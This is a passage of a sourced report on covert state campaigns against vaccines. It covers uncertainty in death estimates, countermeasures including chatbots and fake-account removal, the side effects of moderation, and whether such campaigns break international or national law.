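| Share infected | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Infection fatality rate | 0.21% | 0.86% | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness against death | 40% | 85% | 2.1 |
| Deaths | 2 | About 1,050 | About 630 |

The steps are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest values at once, and if their errors are independent, some will partly cancel out. To allow for this, we take the natural logarithm of each ratio in the last column, square the logarithms, add them up and take the square root of the sum. The result is 3.6, which converts back to a ratio of about 36 between the highest and lowest estimates, or a range of about 7 to 250 deaths. The number of lost vaccinations contributes most of this uncertainty, so better data on a campaign's reach and persuasiveness would narrow the range more than a better estimate of the fatality rate.

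The errors may not be independent, though. A large wave of infections raises the share of unvaccinated people who catch the disease, but it can also frighten hesitant people into getting vaccinated, as the Delta wave probably did in Australia. An estimate that combines the highest loss of vaccinations with the highest infection rate may therefore describe an unlikely scenario.

Even when a vaccination programme is well recorded, estimates of the deaths it prevented span a wide range. *Anatomy of the first six months of COVID-19 vaccination campaign in Italy* estimates that vaccines prevented 29,350 deaths in Italy in the first half of 2021, with the middle half of its simulations running from 16,454 to 42,826. The researchers knew how many doses Italians had received, but anyone studying a covert campaign would also have to estimate how many doses people had refused because of it.

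To attribute deaths to one state, researchers would also need to know what share of the lost vaccinations its campaign caused. The Canadian estimate of 2,800 deaths covers misinformation from every source, including Canadian politicians, American activists and people's own relatives, and the panel did not estimate any foreign state's share. If a foreign state had caused 1% of the harm, it would account for 28 deaths, and if it had caused 10%, it would account for 280.

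The shares attributed to each source might not add up to 100% either. Suppose a man hears that a vaccine is deadly from a Russian website, a local newspaper and his sister, and any one of them would have been enough to make him refuse it. He would still have refused without any one of the three, so by the usual counterfactual test none of them caused the refusal. If he needed to hear it from all three, he would have been vaccinated if any one had been missing, so each could be blamed for the whole loss. Researchers would need to know how many people were in each position, and no published study of the Russian, Chinese or American campaigns has measured that.

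## Which countermeasures work?

Platforms often remove networks of fake accounts before they gain much of an audience, and chatbots can weaken false beliefs about health. But the largest measured increases in vaccination came from tools that also helped people get the vaccine. Nobody has measured how many vaccinations a state's campaign would have prevented without a given countermeasure. The evidence covers separate steps: whether operators can produce their material, whether it reaches people, whether those people believe it, and whether they go to get vaccinated.

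### Banning operators from AI models

A developer can ban a user only from its own service. When ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead without it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) notes that operators typically use several models and platforms. Every influence network in the report used generative AI, for purposes ranging from profile photographs to automated comments. Bans may slow an operator down, but they have not kept AI out of influence operations.

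A ban would hinder an operator more if the developer that imposed it told other developers the same day. But such a warning would not stop the operator from running a model on its own computers.

Meta also keeps material from known influence operations out of the text it uses to train its models. This should make it harder to plant a vaccine story in a model. But the filter can exclude only sources that Meta has already identified, and it doesn't cover articles that a chatbot finds while searching the web.

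### Removing fake accounts

Removal has kept the Russian campaign Doppelganger small on Facebook without ending it. Meta says its automated systems usually block the campaign's advertisements before anyone sees them. In 2022, Meta named the Social Design Agency as a company behind the campaign. The advertisements stopped in January 2026 for more than a month, then returned in March and targeted Hungary before its election. People linked to the company also ran smaller campaigns, one of which had 21 accounts and pages and about 1,300 followers.

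A network run from France and Spain, probably by freelancers working for Russians, did much better, with about 184,200 followers. Its targets included Burkina Faso and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It first ran patriotic advertisements with no political content, then showed political posts to its followers. A campaign against a vaccine could gather an audience the same way. The operators spent about $21,400 on advertising, or roughly 12 cents per follower, so they could afford to start again after Meta removed the pages. But the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that OpenAI also investigated, spent about $6,400 and had only around 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram.

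Meta found these networks through their behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. It warns that defenders may lose their advantage once operators can hand whole campaigns to AI agents. Operators may also find it easier to buy accounts that look established. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for use once they had aged. All this evidence comes from Meta's reports on its own work, which would not include networks it missed.

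### Labels and the retreat of the platforms

Platforms can also leave a post up and add context. On X, users write and rate "Community Notes" that appear under misleading posts. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a note reduced a post's later spread by 61% and raised the odds that its author would delete it by 94%. Because the second figure refers to odds, if 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, about 18% would do so after a note. A note also does not help people who saw the post before the note appeared.

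Some platforms now do less about vaccine misinformation than they did during the pandemic. YouTube banned false claims about approved vaccines in 2021. In September 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, told a Republican congressman that it would reinstate creators banned for misinformation about COVID-19 or elections, according to Malay Mail's *YouTube lets banned creators back, ending Covid and US election blocks* (2025). BOOM's *YouTube to Restore Accounts Removed for Covid-19, Election Policy Violations* describes the change as a limited pilot for selected creators. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. It has also moved from quarterly to half-yearly threat reports, which cover the networks it removes (Meta, 2026).

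It is unclear how much this retreat will affect vaccination. Flagged misinformation drew few views on Facebook in early 2021, but its audience could grow if the platform's restrictions had kept it small.

### Exposing the sponsor

Publicity can stop a commercial operation quickly, as it did with Fazze's attack on Pfizer. States have less to lose from exposure. The Social Design Agency kept working after Meta named it, and African Initiative was still active in May 2026, long after the United States and France had exposed it. Exposure can still warn journalists and influencers whom a sponsor hopes to recruit.

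Governments can also alert platforms to suspicious accounts. In November 2026, Meta removed thousands of accounts that Taiwan had flagged while investigating Chinese influence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*.

The United States has closed or shrunk several offices that countered foreign disinformation. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024, under President Biden, after Congress did not extend its mandate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025. The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation* reports that the department put all 40 staff on leave and had dismissed about 80 contractors a month earlier. Axios reports that the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cut the offices that exchanged information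 with companies about foreign campaigns. Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China’s US disinformation campaigns* predicted that the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center would shrink too.

Rubio accused the State Department office of wasting money and working to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the office's predecessor "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). Democrats replied that closing the office would leave the global information space to Russia and China, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. Issue One, a political reform group, said that stopping foreign disinformation should have bipartisan support.

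The two sides are partly arguing about different activities. The State Department described African Initiative's funding and staff in February 2024 without needing to remove any American's post. A government could forbid officials to press for such removals and still track foreign campaigns, but closing the office ended all its work.

European agencies, AI developers and platforms still publish investigations, and nobody has measured the effect of the closures. In 2026 Lawfare, a national security publication, suggested that the closed office could have coordinated American diplomats' influence work, and noted that the Pentagon's psychological operations had a poor record. The campaign against Sinovac supports that criticism. Reuters, not a government office, revealed the campaign, so official tracking cannot replace independent journalism.

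### Warnings, prompts and corrections

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as emotionally manipulative language. When they ran the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques. The researchers did not measure vaccination. This kind of prebunking may also do little against an accurate report of a death after vaccination, which need not use any of the techniques.

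Accuracy prompts ask people to consider whether something is true before they share it. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced intention to share false headlines by 10% compared with no prompt. If that lowered a campaign's reach by 10%, the low estimate in the worked example would fall from 20,000 lost vaccinations to 18,000. The gain is modest, but the prompts cost almost nothing. They cannot stop people from sharing a false story they believe, or a true one that misleads.

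Some health officials fear that correcting a false claim will spread it further. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) examined Japanese posts on X about "shedding", the false idea that vaccinated people give off something harmful to those around them. After corrections circulated, reposts of the claim declined. People may have lost interest for other reasons, so the decline doesn't prove that the corrections worked, but it is evidence against a large backfire.

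Conversations with a chatbot have a larger effect on belief. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while it rose by less than 1 point in a comparison group. About 12% went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with under 1% of the comparison group.

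When the researchers told participants that the same chatbot was a person, confidence fell by about 13 points. That difference would favour covert campaigns, because a fake persona can pose as a nurse while an honest health service has to say that its chatbot is an AI. But the evidence for it is mixed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a similar experiment with 955 people, on a range of conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, in which the label made no significant difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI when the subject is their health, or have become warier of it in general.

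*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. A government's vaccine chatbot could face the same problem where vaccination is a partisan issue, and a hostile campaign could make it worse by attacking the chatbot instead of the vaccine.

### Chatbots that promote vaccination

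Three trials recorded whether people got vaccinated, not just what they believed. The trials by Sehgal and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, described earlier, concerned the HPV vaccine. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied 610 adults of Indian, Pakistani or Nepali origin in Hong Kong who had received neither vaccine in the past year. Half could contact trained staff and use a chatbot that followed a prepared script instead of generating its own answers.

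| Trial and vaccine | Effect on attitudes | Vaccinated, compared with people who had no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | Intention rose, but the effect was gone after 45 days | No detectable increase |
| Hou and colleagues, HPV | No significant change in willingness or confidence | 1.3% against 0.1% after two weeks |
| Wong and colleagues, influenza | Confidence rose | 68.0% against 2.0% after three months |
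| Wong and colleagues, COVID-19 | Confidence rose | 2.3% against 0.7% after three months, possibly by chance |

The effect on influenza vaccination was unusually large, and other programmes are unlikely to match it. The participants came from community centres and associations, and everyone given the chatbot logged in at least six times. The chatbot also sent reminders and helped people find a vaccination centre and book an appointment. Because so few people in the comparison group were vaccinated, the plausible range for the effect is very wide, from about 9 to 137 times that group's vaccination rate.

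By three months, confidence in the influenza and COVID-19 vaccines had each risen by about 1.6 points more in the chatbot group than in the comparison group, but only influenza vaccination rose clearly. Low confidence was apparently not the main reason people didn't get a COVID-19 dose. About 77% had caught COVID-19 in the past year, so some may have felt they didn't need the vaccine.

In the trial by Hou and colleagues, 89% of the people who used the chatbot asked about safety and side effects. Parents with access to it became slightly better at recognising rumours, improving from 2.5 to 2.7 out of 4, while the other parents stayed at 2.4. The chatbot therefore corrected some false beliefs, but bookings rose much more than expected from the change in beliefs. None of the three trials tested people whom a hostile campaign was targeting at the time.

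### AI-written replies to anti-vaccine posts

Researchers have also used AI to answer anti-vaccine posts. In *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025) had a small OpenAI model reply to tweets. Other AI models and four people, two of them hesitant about vaccines, judged the replies better when the researchers told the model which worries a tweet expressed, such as side effects or drug-company profits. The study did not test whether the replies changed anyone's willingness to be vaccinated.

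Li and colleagues asked 550 social media users to write replies to two sceptical posts, one built on statistics and one on a personal story. Participants who had help from an AI rated the effectiveness of their replies at about 6.0 to 6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for those who wrote alone. However, they felt that the replies sounded less like themselves, and they were no more willing to post them.

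That is a weakness if the aim is to get more people to reply. Past experience of answering such posts predicted willingness to reply much better than AI help did. The writers also rated their own replies, and a hesitant reader might judge them differently.

### Listening and candour

Health services can respond to a rumour without knowing who started it. The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance (AIRA), a WHO-led network, tracks health rumours and questions across the continent. WHO Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Insights Report, 1 January–28 February 2026* (2026) covers mpox in Madagascar, a hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau and a long-running rumour about stolen genitals in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It also lists gaps in public information about lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV. Filling those gaps may be the most useful response, because a clear answer in the local language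 gives people and chatbots a reliable source. There is no estimate of how many vaccinations this monitoring has saved.

Someone local then has to give the answer. In KFF's survey, some Americans who had been waiting got vaccinated after talking to a doctor. In Pakistan, the decline in vaccination eased after vaccinators enlisted religious leaders. Neither case is an experiment, and other things were changing at the same time. Still, health workers have the familiarity that fake personas try to imitate, and they can also vaccinate people themselves.

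Candour from health agencies matters most when a frightening story about vaccines is true. Such stories seem to have done far more harm on Facebook than flagged falsehoods did, and fact-checkers cannot honestly call them false. Readers lack context, and health agencies are best placed to supply it.

Before a vaccine rollout, a health agency can publish how many recipients it would expect to die soon after the injection from other causes. If a country vaccinates a million people from a group in which one person in ten dies each year, about 1,900 of them will die within a week of the injection even if the vaccine harms nobody. Reports of individual deaths will be less surprising if the agency has already published that figure. The agency can then compare the actual number with the expected one, say when it will finish investigating, and publish the result even if the vaccine turns out to be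 at fault.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. People who read a frank account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust. The Philippine dengue vaccine scare began with an honest announcement by the manufacturer, but by then hundreds of thousands of children had received the vaccine. Telling people about drawbacks early, while they can still act on the information, seems the better policy even if fewer people get vaccinated at first.

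### Harm from the countermeasures themselves

Measures against disinformation can silence people with legitimate doubts. Health agencies revise their advice as evidence arrives, so a platform that removes every claim contradicting that advice will sometimes remove one that proves correct. Alphabet conceded in its letter that reliance on health authorities "should never come at the expense of public debate", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that moderation can backfire when people see it as censorship.

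Platforms often make mistakes even when their rules are sound. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that about one in ten of its removals was an error. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes restrictions on a US protest coalition, a Senate candidate in Florida and the Brazilian president's campaign, all of which Meta blamed on errors in its systems.

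Automated checks of what posts say would probably make more such mistakes. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes a program that agreed with human fact-checkers on about 90% of tweets about COVID-19. Suppose a program that is right 90% of the time checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 are false. It would flag 90 false posts and 990 accurate ones, so more than nine in ten flagged posts would be accurate. Such programs also do worse on subjects they were not trained on, such as a new vaccine.

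Platforms can act against false identities instead of opinions. Meta says it removes influence networks for deceiving people about who they are, whatever they post. Under that rule, a platform can remove a fake nurse's account without acting against a real mother who shares the nurse's meme. It also doesn't have to decide whether a reported side effect is real while scientists are still investigating. The rule does not cover a state's official accounts or real influencers who hide a payment, so those cases need clear labels and disclosure.

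Efforts to counter disinformation can also reduce trust in accurate information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. A health department that uses these methods could therefore reduce belief in its own advice.

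Many falsehoods don't justify that risk. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assessed 112 examples of false or misleading AI content and found that 66 (59%) had little or no potential to cause specific harm. The examples were not a random sample, so the share could differ elsewhere. A rumour that has reached only a few hundred people may be best left to the health workers who hear it. Once many people are asking about it, a health department can answer the claim without announcing that the public is under attack.

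## Is it illegal, and who can be held responsible?

A state that covertly persuades another country's people to refuse a pandemic vaccine may well break international law, but lawyers disagree about which rule it breaks. No court appears to have held a state responsible for doing so. The clearest rules cover hacking, armed force and biological weapons. They are harder to apply to persuasion because it causes harm only through people's own decisions.

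In a hypothetical peacetime case, one government, the sponsor, uses fake accounts and paid influencers to convince people in another country that a pandemic vaccine causes infertility. Some of them refuse the vaccine, catch the disease and die. In *Cyber Attacks and Cyber (Mis)information Operations During a Pandemic*, Milanovic and Schmitt (2020) examine how the general rules of international law apply to campaigns like this. Both are professors of international law, and Schmitt edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert guide to the law on cyber operations.

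### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Milanovic and Schmitt argue that a foreign state can violate it online by causing damage or injury there, including illness, or by interfering with work that only governments do, even if nobody falls ill. They count managing a pandemic as such work.

The first test seems to fit the hypothetical case. Milanovic and Schmitt say that tricking people into swallowing something harmful would violate the sovereignty of the country where they fall ill. Tricking people into refusing a vaccine is different, because the virus does the harm and the sponsor did not introduce the virus. Milanovic and Schmitt discuss this objection in connection with cyberattacks on hospitals, and concede that it has "some force".

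Urs, Dias and colleagues (2023), in *The International Law Protections against Cyber Operations Targeting the Healthcare Sector*, are more doubtful. A person who reads a false claim still has to believe it and act on it, so the link between the message and the illness is often weak. They would ask whether the sponsor could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and they expect many campaigns to fail even that fairly permissive test. In this case, the sponsor could easily have foreseen that unvaccinated people would catch the disease, but it would be harder to show that people refused the vaccine because of the sponsor's messages.

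The second test avoids that problem but may stretch the idea of interference. Someone who hacks a booking system stops officials from doing their work, but clinics can still offer vaccines while a rumour spreads. Milanovic and Schmitt say only that misinformation "might" violate sovereignty in this way.

Governments also disagree about the rule on sovereignty. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break, and the United States had not taken a clear position when Milanovic and Schmitt wrote. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed the *Tallinn Manual*'s approach, according to *Scenario 20* from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. Iran objects to unlawful intrusion into computer systems, a standard that would not cover a Facebook post. France objects both to intrusion and to "any effects produced on French territory by digital means", so it would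 have a stronger claim than Britain on the same facts.

### Is deception coercion?

International law also forbids coercive intervention in matters that a state may decide for itself, such as how to handle an epidemic. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, but did not define it. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Revisiting Coercion* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, describing the concept as "particularly undertheorized and underdeveloped".

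Milanovic's *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* distinguishes two kinds of coercion: threatening or inflicting harm to extract a concession from a state, and depriving a state of control over its own choices. A state running a covert campaign makes no demands, so only the second kind could apply.

Whether it applies may depend on the content of the lie. Milanovic and Schmitt would call it coercion if a state falsely announced that a hospital had stopped taking COVID-19 patients, provided that the lie was meant to make part of the government's plan fail and did so. They are less sure about false testing statistics or misleading claims that a government should relax its restrictions. They compare the hospital lie to altering a vote count, and the other falsehoods to Russia's leaks and false stories about Hillary Clinton in 2016. By this reasoning,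 fake messages cancelling vaccination appointments would be coercive, but an infertility rumour might count only as influence, even if it stopped more people from getting vaccinated.

New Zealand's position comes closest to covering the hypothetical case. Urs and colleagues report that its government said in 2020 that a prolonged, coordinated disinformation operation could be coercive if it significantly undermined public health efforts during a pandemic. Australia considers whether the sponsor intended to coerce, so a sponsor could argue that it wanted only to embarrass a rival vaccine maker, as the Pentagon wanted to embarrass China. Germany asks whether an online measure is comparable in scale and effect to offline coercion. Denmark notes that neither treaties nor customary law defines coercion.

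Urs and colleagues argue that the rule protects the choices of states, not those of individual citizens. They therefore reject both some scholars' argument that people who willingly change their minds have not been coerced and others' argument that deceived people have not chosen freely. Their view seems right, and it makes the scale of the damage important. The low estimate in the earlier worked example was a fall in coverage of 0.2 percentage points, which hardly amounts to losing control of a vaccination programme. A regional boycott like the one against the polio vaccine in Nigeria would be a much stronger case.

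The Hoover Institution's *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* argues that states should interpret the rule against intervention to cover strategic covert deception. The Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* calls the rule's coercion test increasingly outdated for online disinformation. Both argue for changing how states apply the rule, which suggests that it does not clearly cover persuasion now.

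Milanovic and Schmitt also think that misinformation could amount to an illegal use of force if it directly caused enough sickness or death. That label would be dangerous because the United States claims the right to respond with force to any illegal use of force, so a dispute over propaganda could become a justification for war.

### Stopping campaigns by others

A government may also be responsible for failing to stop someone else's campaign. Milanovic and Schmitt argue that states must take feasible steps to end operations from their territory that seriously harm another state's rights. On this view, nobody would have to prove that Russia hired Fazze, the agency that attacked Western vaccines, only that Russia knew about the campaign and could have stopped it.

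But the duty covers only conduct that would have been illegal if the government had done it itself, so whether it applies depends on the unsettled questions about sovereignty and coercion. States also disagree about whether the duty is binding. France accepts that it is, but UN expert groups wrote in 2013 and 2015 only that states "should" try to prevent such operations.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC) has published several statements by international lawyers on these questions. *The Oxford Statement on the International Law Protections Against Cyber Operations* (May 2020) says that states must try to stop cyber operations from their territory that would harm health facilities abroad. *The Second Oxford Statement on International Law Protections of the Healthcare Sector* (August 2020) extends this protection to the research, manufacture and distribution of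 COVID-19 vaccines, but neither statement mentions disinformation.

ELAC's June 2021 *Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* gives false claims about vaccines as an example of harmful information operations. Its signatories agreed that states must not use such operations to violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention. But it does not repeat the duty to stop private campaigns aimed at other countries. A broad duty of that kind could give governments an excuse for censorship. The statement does not bind any state, because its 111 signatories, including Milanovic and Schmitt, signed as lawyers and not on behalf of governments.

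### The rights to life and health

Milanovic and Schmitt think human rights law in many ways fits this kind of harm better, because the victims are people rather than states. They conclude that a government violates its own population's rights to life and health if it knowingly spreads misinformation that harms their health. The main dispute is whether a government owes the same duty to people abroad.

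Two UN committees interpret states' human rights obligations broadly. The Human Rights Committee says that a state must respect the right to life of anyone whose life its activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that states must respect the right to health in other countries. Under these interpretations, the hypothetical sponsor would violate both rights if its campaign contributed enough to the deaths.

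The European Court of Human Rights has been much more restrictive. In 2001 it rejected a case about a NATO air strike on Belgrade because the victims were not within the jurisdiction of the states that had bombed them. By that reasoning, a state's social media posts are unlikely to bring the people who read them within its jurisdiction. The court did hold Russia responsible in 2021 for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London, but Russian agents had targeted one man in person.

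The treaties also do not bind every state. The United States has never ratified the covenant that contains the right to health, and China has not ratified the one that contains the right to life. Russia belongs to both but left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022. The United States has also long argued that the covenant containing the right to life does not apply outside US territory. The Oxford statement on information operations does not settle that dispute, because it refers only to the rights of people "within their jurisdiction".

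### The weapons and health treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention does not cover disinformation. It bans making, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification, along with equipment for using them as weapons, and a false story is none of these. Bernard and colleagues argue that disinformation can have the same effects as a biological weapon, but the convention defines weapons by what they are made of and what they are for, not by their effects alone. Even if the sponsor had also released the virus, the convention would prohibit only the release, not the rumours about the vaccine.

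The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries detect and report outbreaks. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 require countries to develop domestic capacity to deal with misinformation and disinformation, but they do not expressly forbid governments from deceiving people abroad. The United States rejected the amendments.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is similar. Its preamble mentions preventing misinformation and disinformation, and its main text calls on countries to improve public understanding of science and access to accurate information about pandemics. It does not ban state disinformation. It cannot take effect until members agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and 60 countries or regional bodies ratify the agreement.

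### National and European law

American restrictions on government propaganda mainly protect Americans. One law forbids the Defense Department to spend money on propaganda inside the United States unless Congress has authorised it, and another forbids covert action intended to influence American public opinion or media. Neither law protects Filipinos, whose main protection is the Pentagon's own policy. The Pentagon tightened that policy after the Sinovac campaign, but a future defence secretary could loosen it.

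Sanctions are easier to impose than legal liability, because a government can freeze assets and ban travel without proving that anyone missed a vaccination. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind the Doppelganger campaign. That October the EU created a programme of sanctions against Russian destabilisation, including information manipulation, and in December it sanctioned African Initiative and its chief editor. Sanctions can make it harder to pay for advertising and web hosting, but Doppelganger was still running advertisements in 2026.

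The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on platforms, not on the states that misuse them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks to public health, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover if they don't. The act does not itself make false claims about vaccines illegal. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy a "verified" badge without meaningful checks on who they were. An account posing as a nurse looks more believable with such a badge, so enforcing this rule could help against covert campaigns.

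The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. It also requires people who use generative AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. The act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the detectable marks.

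These labels will do little against a covert state campaign. An operator posing as a nurse will not disclose that AI wrote the posts, and one who runs an open-weight model privately may be able to produce content without the marks. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Obstacles to holding anyone liable

A government bringing a claim must first show that another state was responsible. The actions of soldiers and intelligence officers count as the state's own. A private firm's actions count if the firm acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A contract like General Dynamics IT's would be strong evidence of this, but Fazze's client is still unknown. Money alone may not be enough. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that funding and arming the Contra rebels did not make the United States responsible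 for everything they did, although the support itself was illegal. A sponsor that pays a friendly news site but lets its editor choose the stories might therefore avoid responsibility for individual articles.

Harm is also hard to prove, because nobody has measured how many vaccinations any of these campaigns prevented. This matters most for compensation. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice required a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the violation and the damage. A country that based its claim on interference with its pandemic response might still obtain a ruling that the sponsor had broken the law, even if it could not prove that the campaign caused any deaths.

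A state bringing a claim would also need a court with jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and Russia and China have not given general acceptance either. Some treaties give the court jurisdiction over disputes about their own terms, but the main rules on sovereignty and intervention come from customary law.

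Bereaved families have even fewer options. Courts in their own country will usually treat a foreign government as immune. US law lets people sue the government for wrongful injury, but excludes claims that arise abroad. People can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee about Russia but not about the United States or China, and the committee cannot enforce its findings. Suing a contractor may be more realistic, but the contractor could claim some of the government's immunity, and the family would have to show that the contractor's posts had changed a particular person's decision.

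The Philippine Senate's inquiry went ahead without some of the witnesses it had requested, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The secret US anti-vax scandal in Philippines is boiling* (2024). In its letter to Manila, the Pentagon did not apologize but said it had "vastly improved oversight and accountability" since 2022, according to Pearls and Irritations' *US military admits ‘missteps’ for anti-vax propaganda*.
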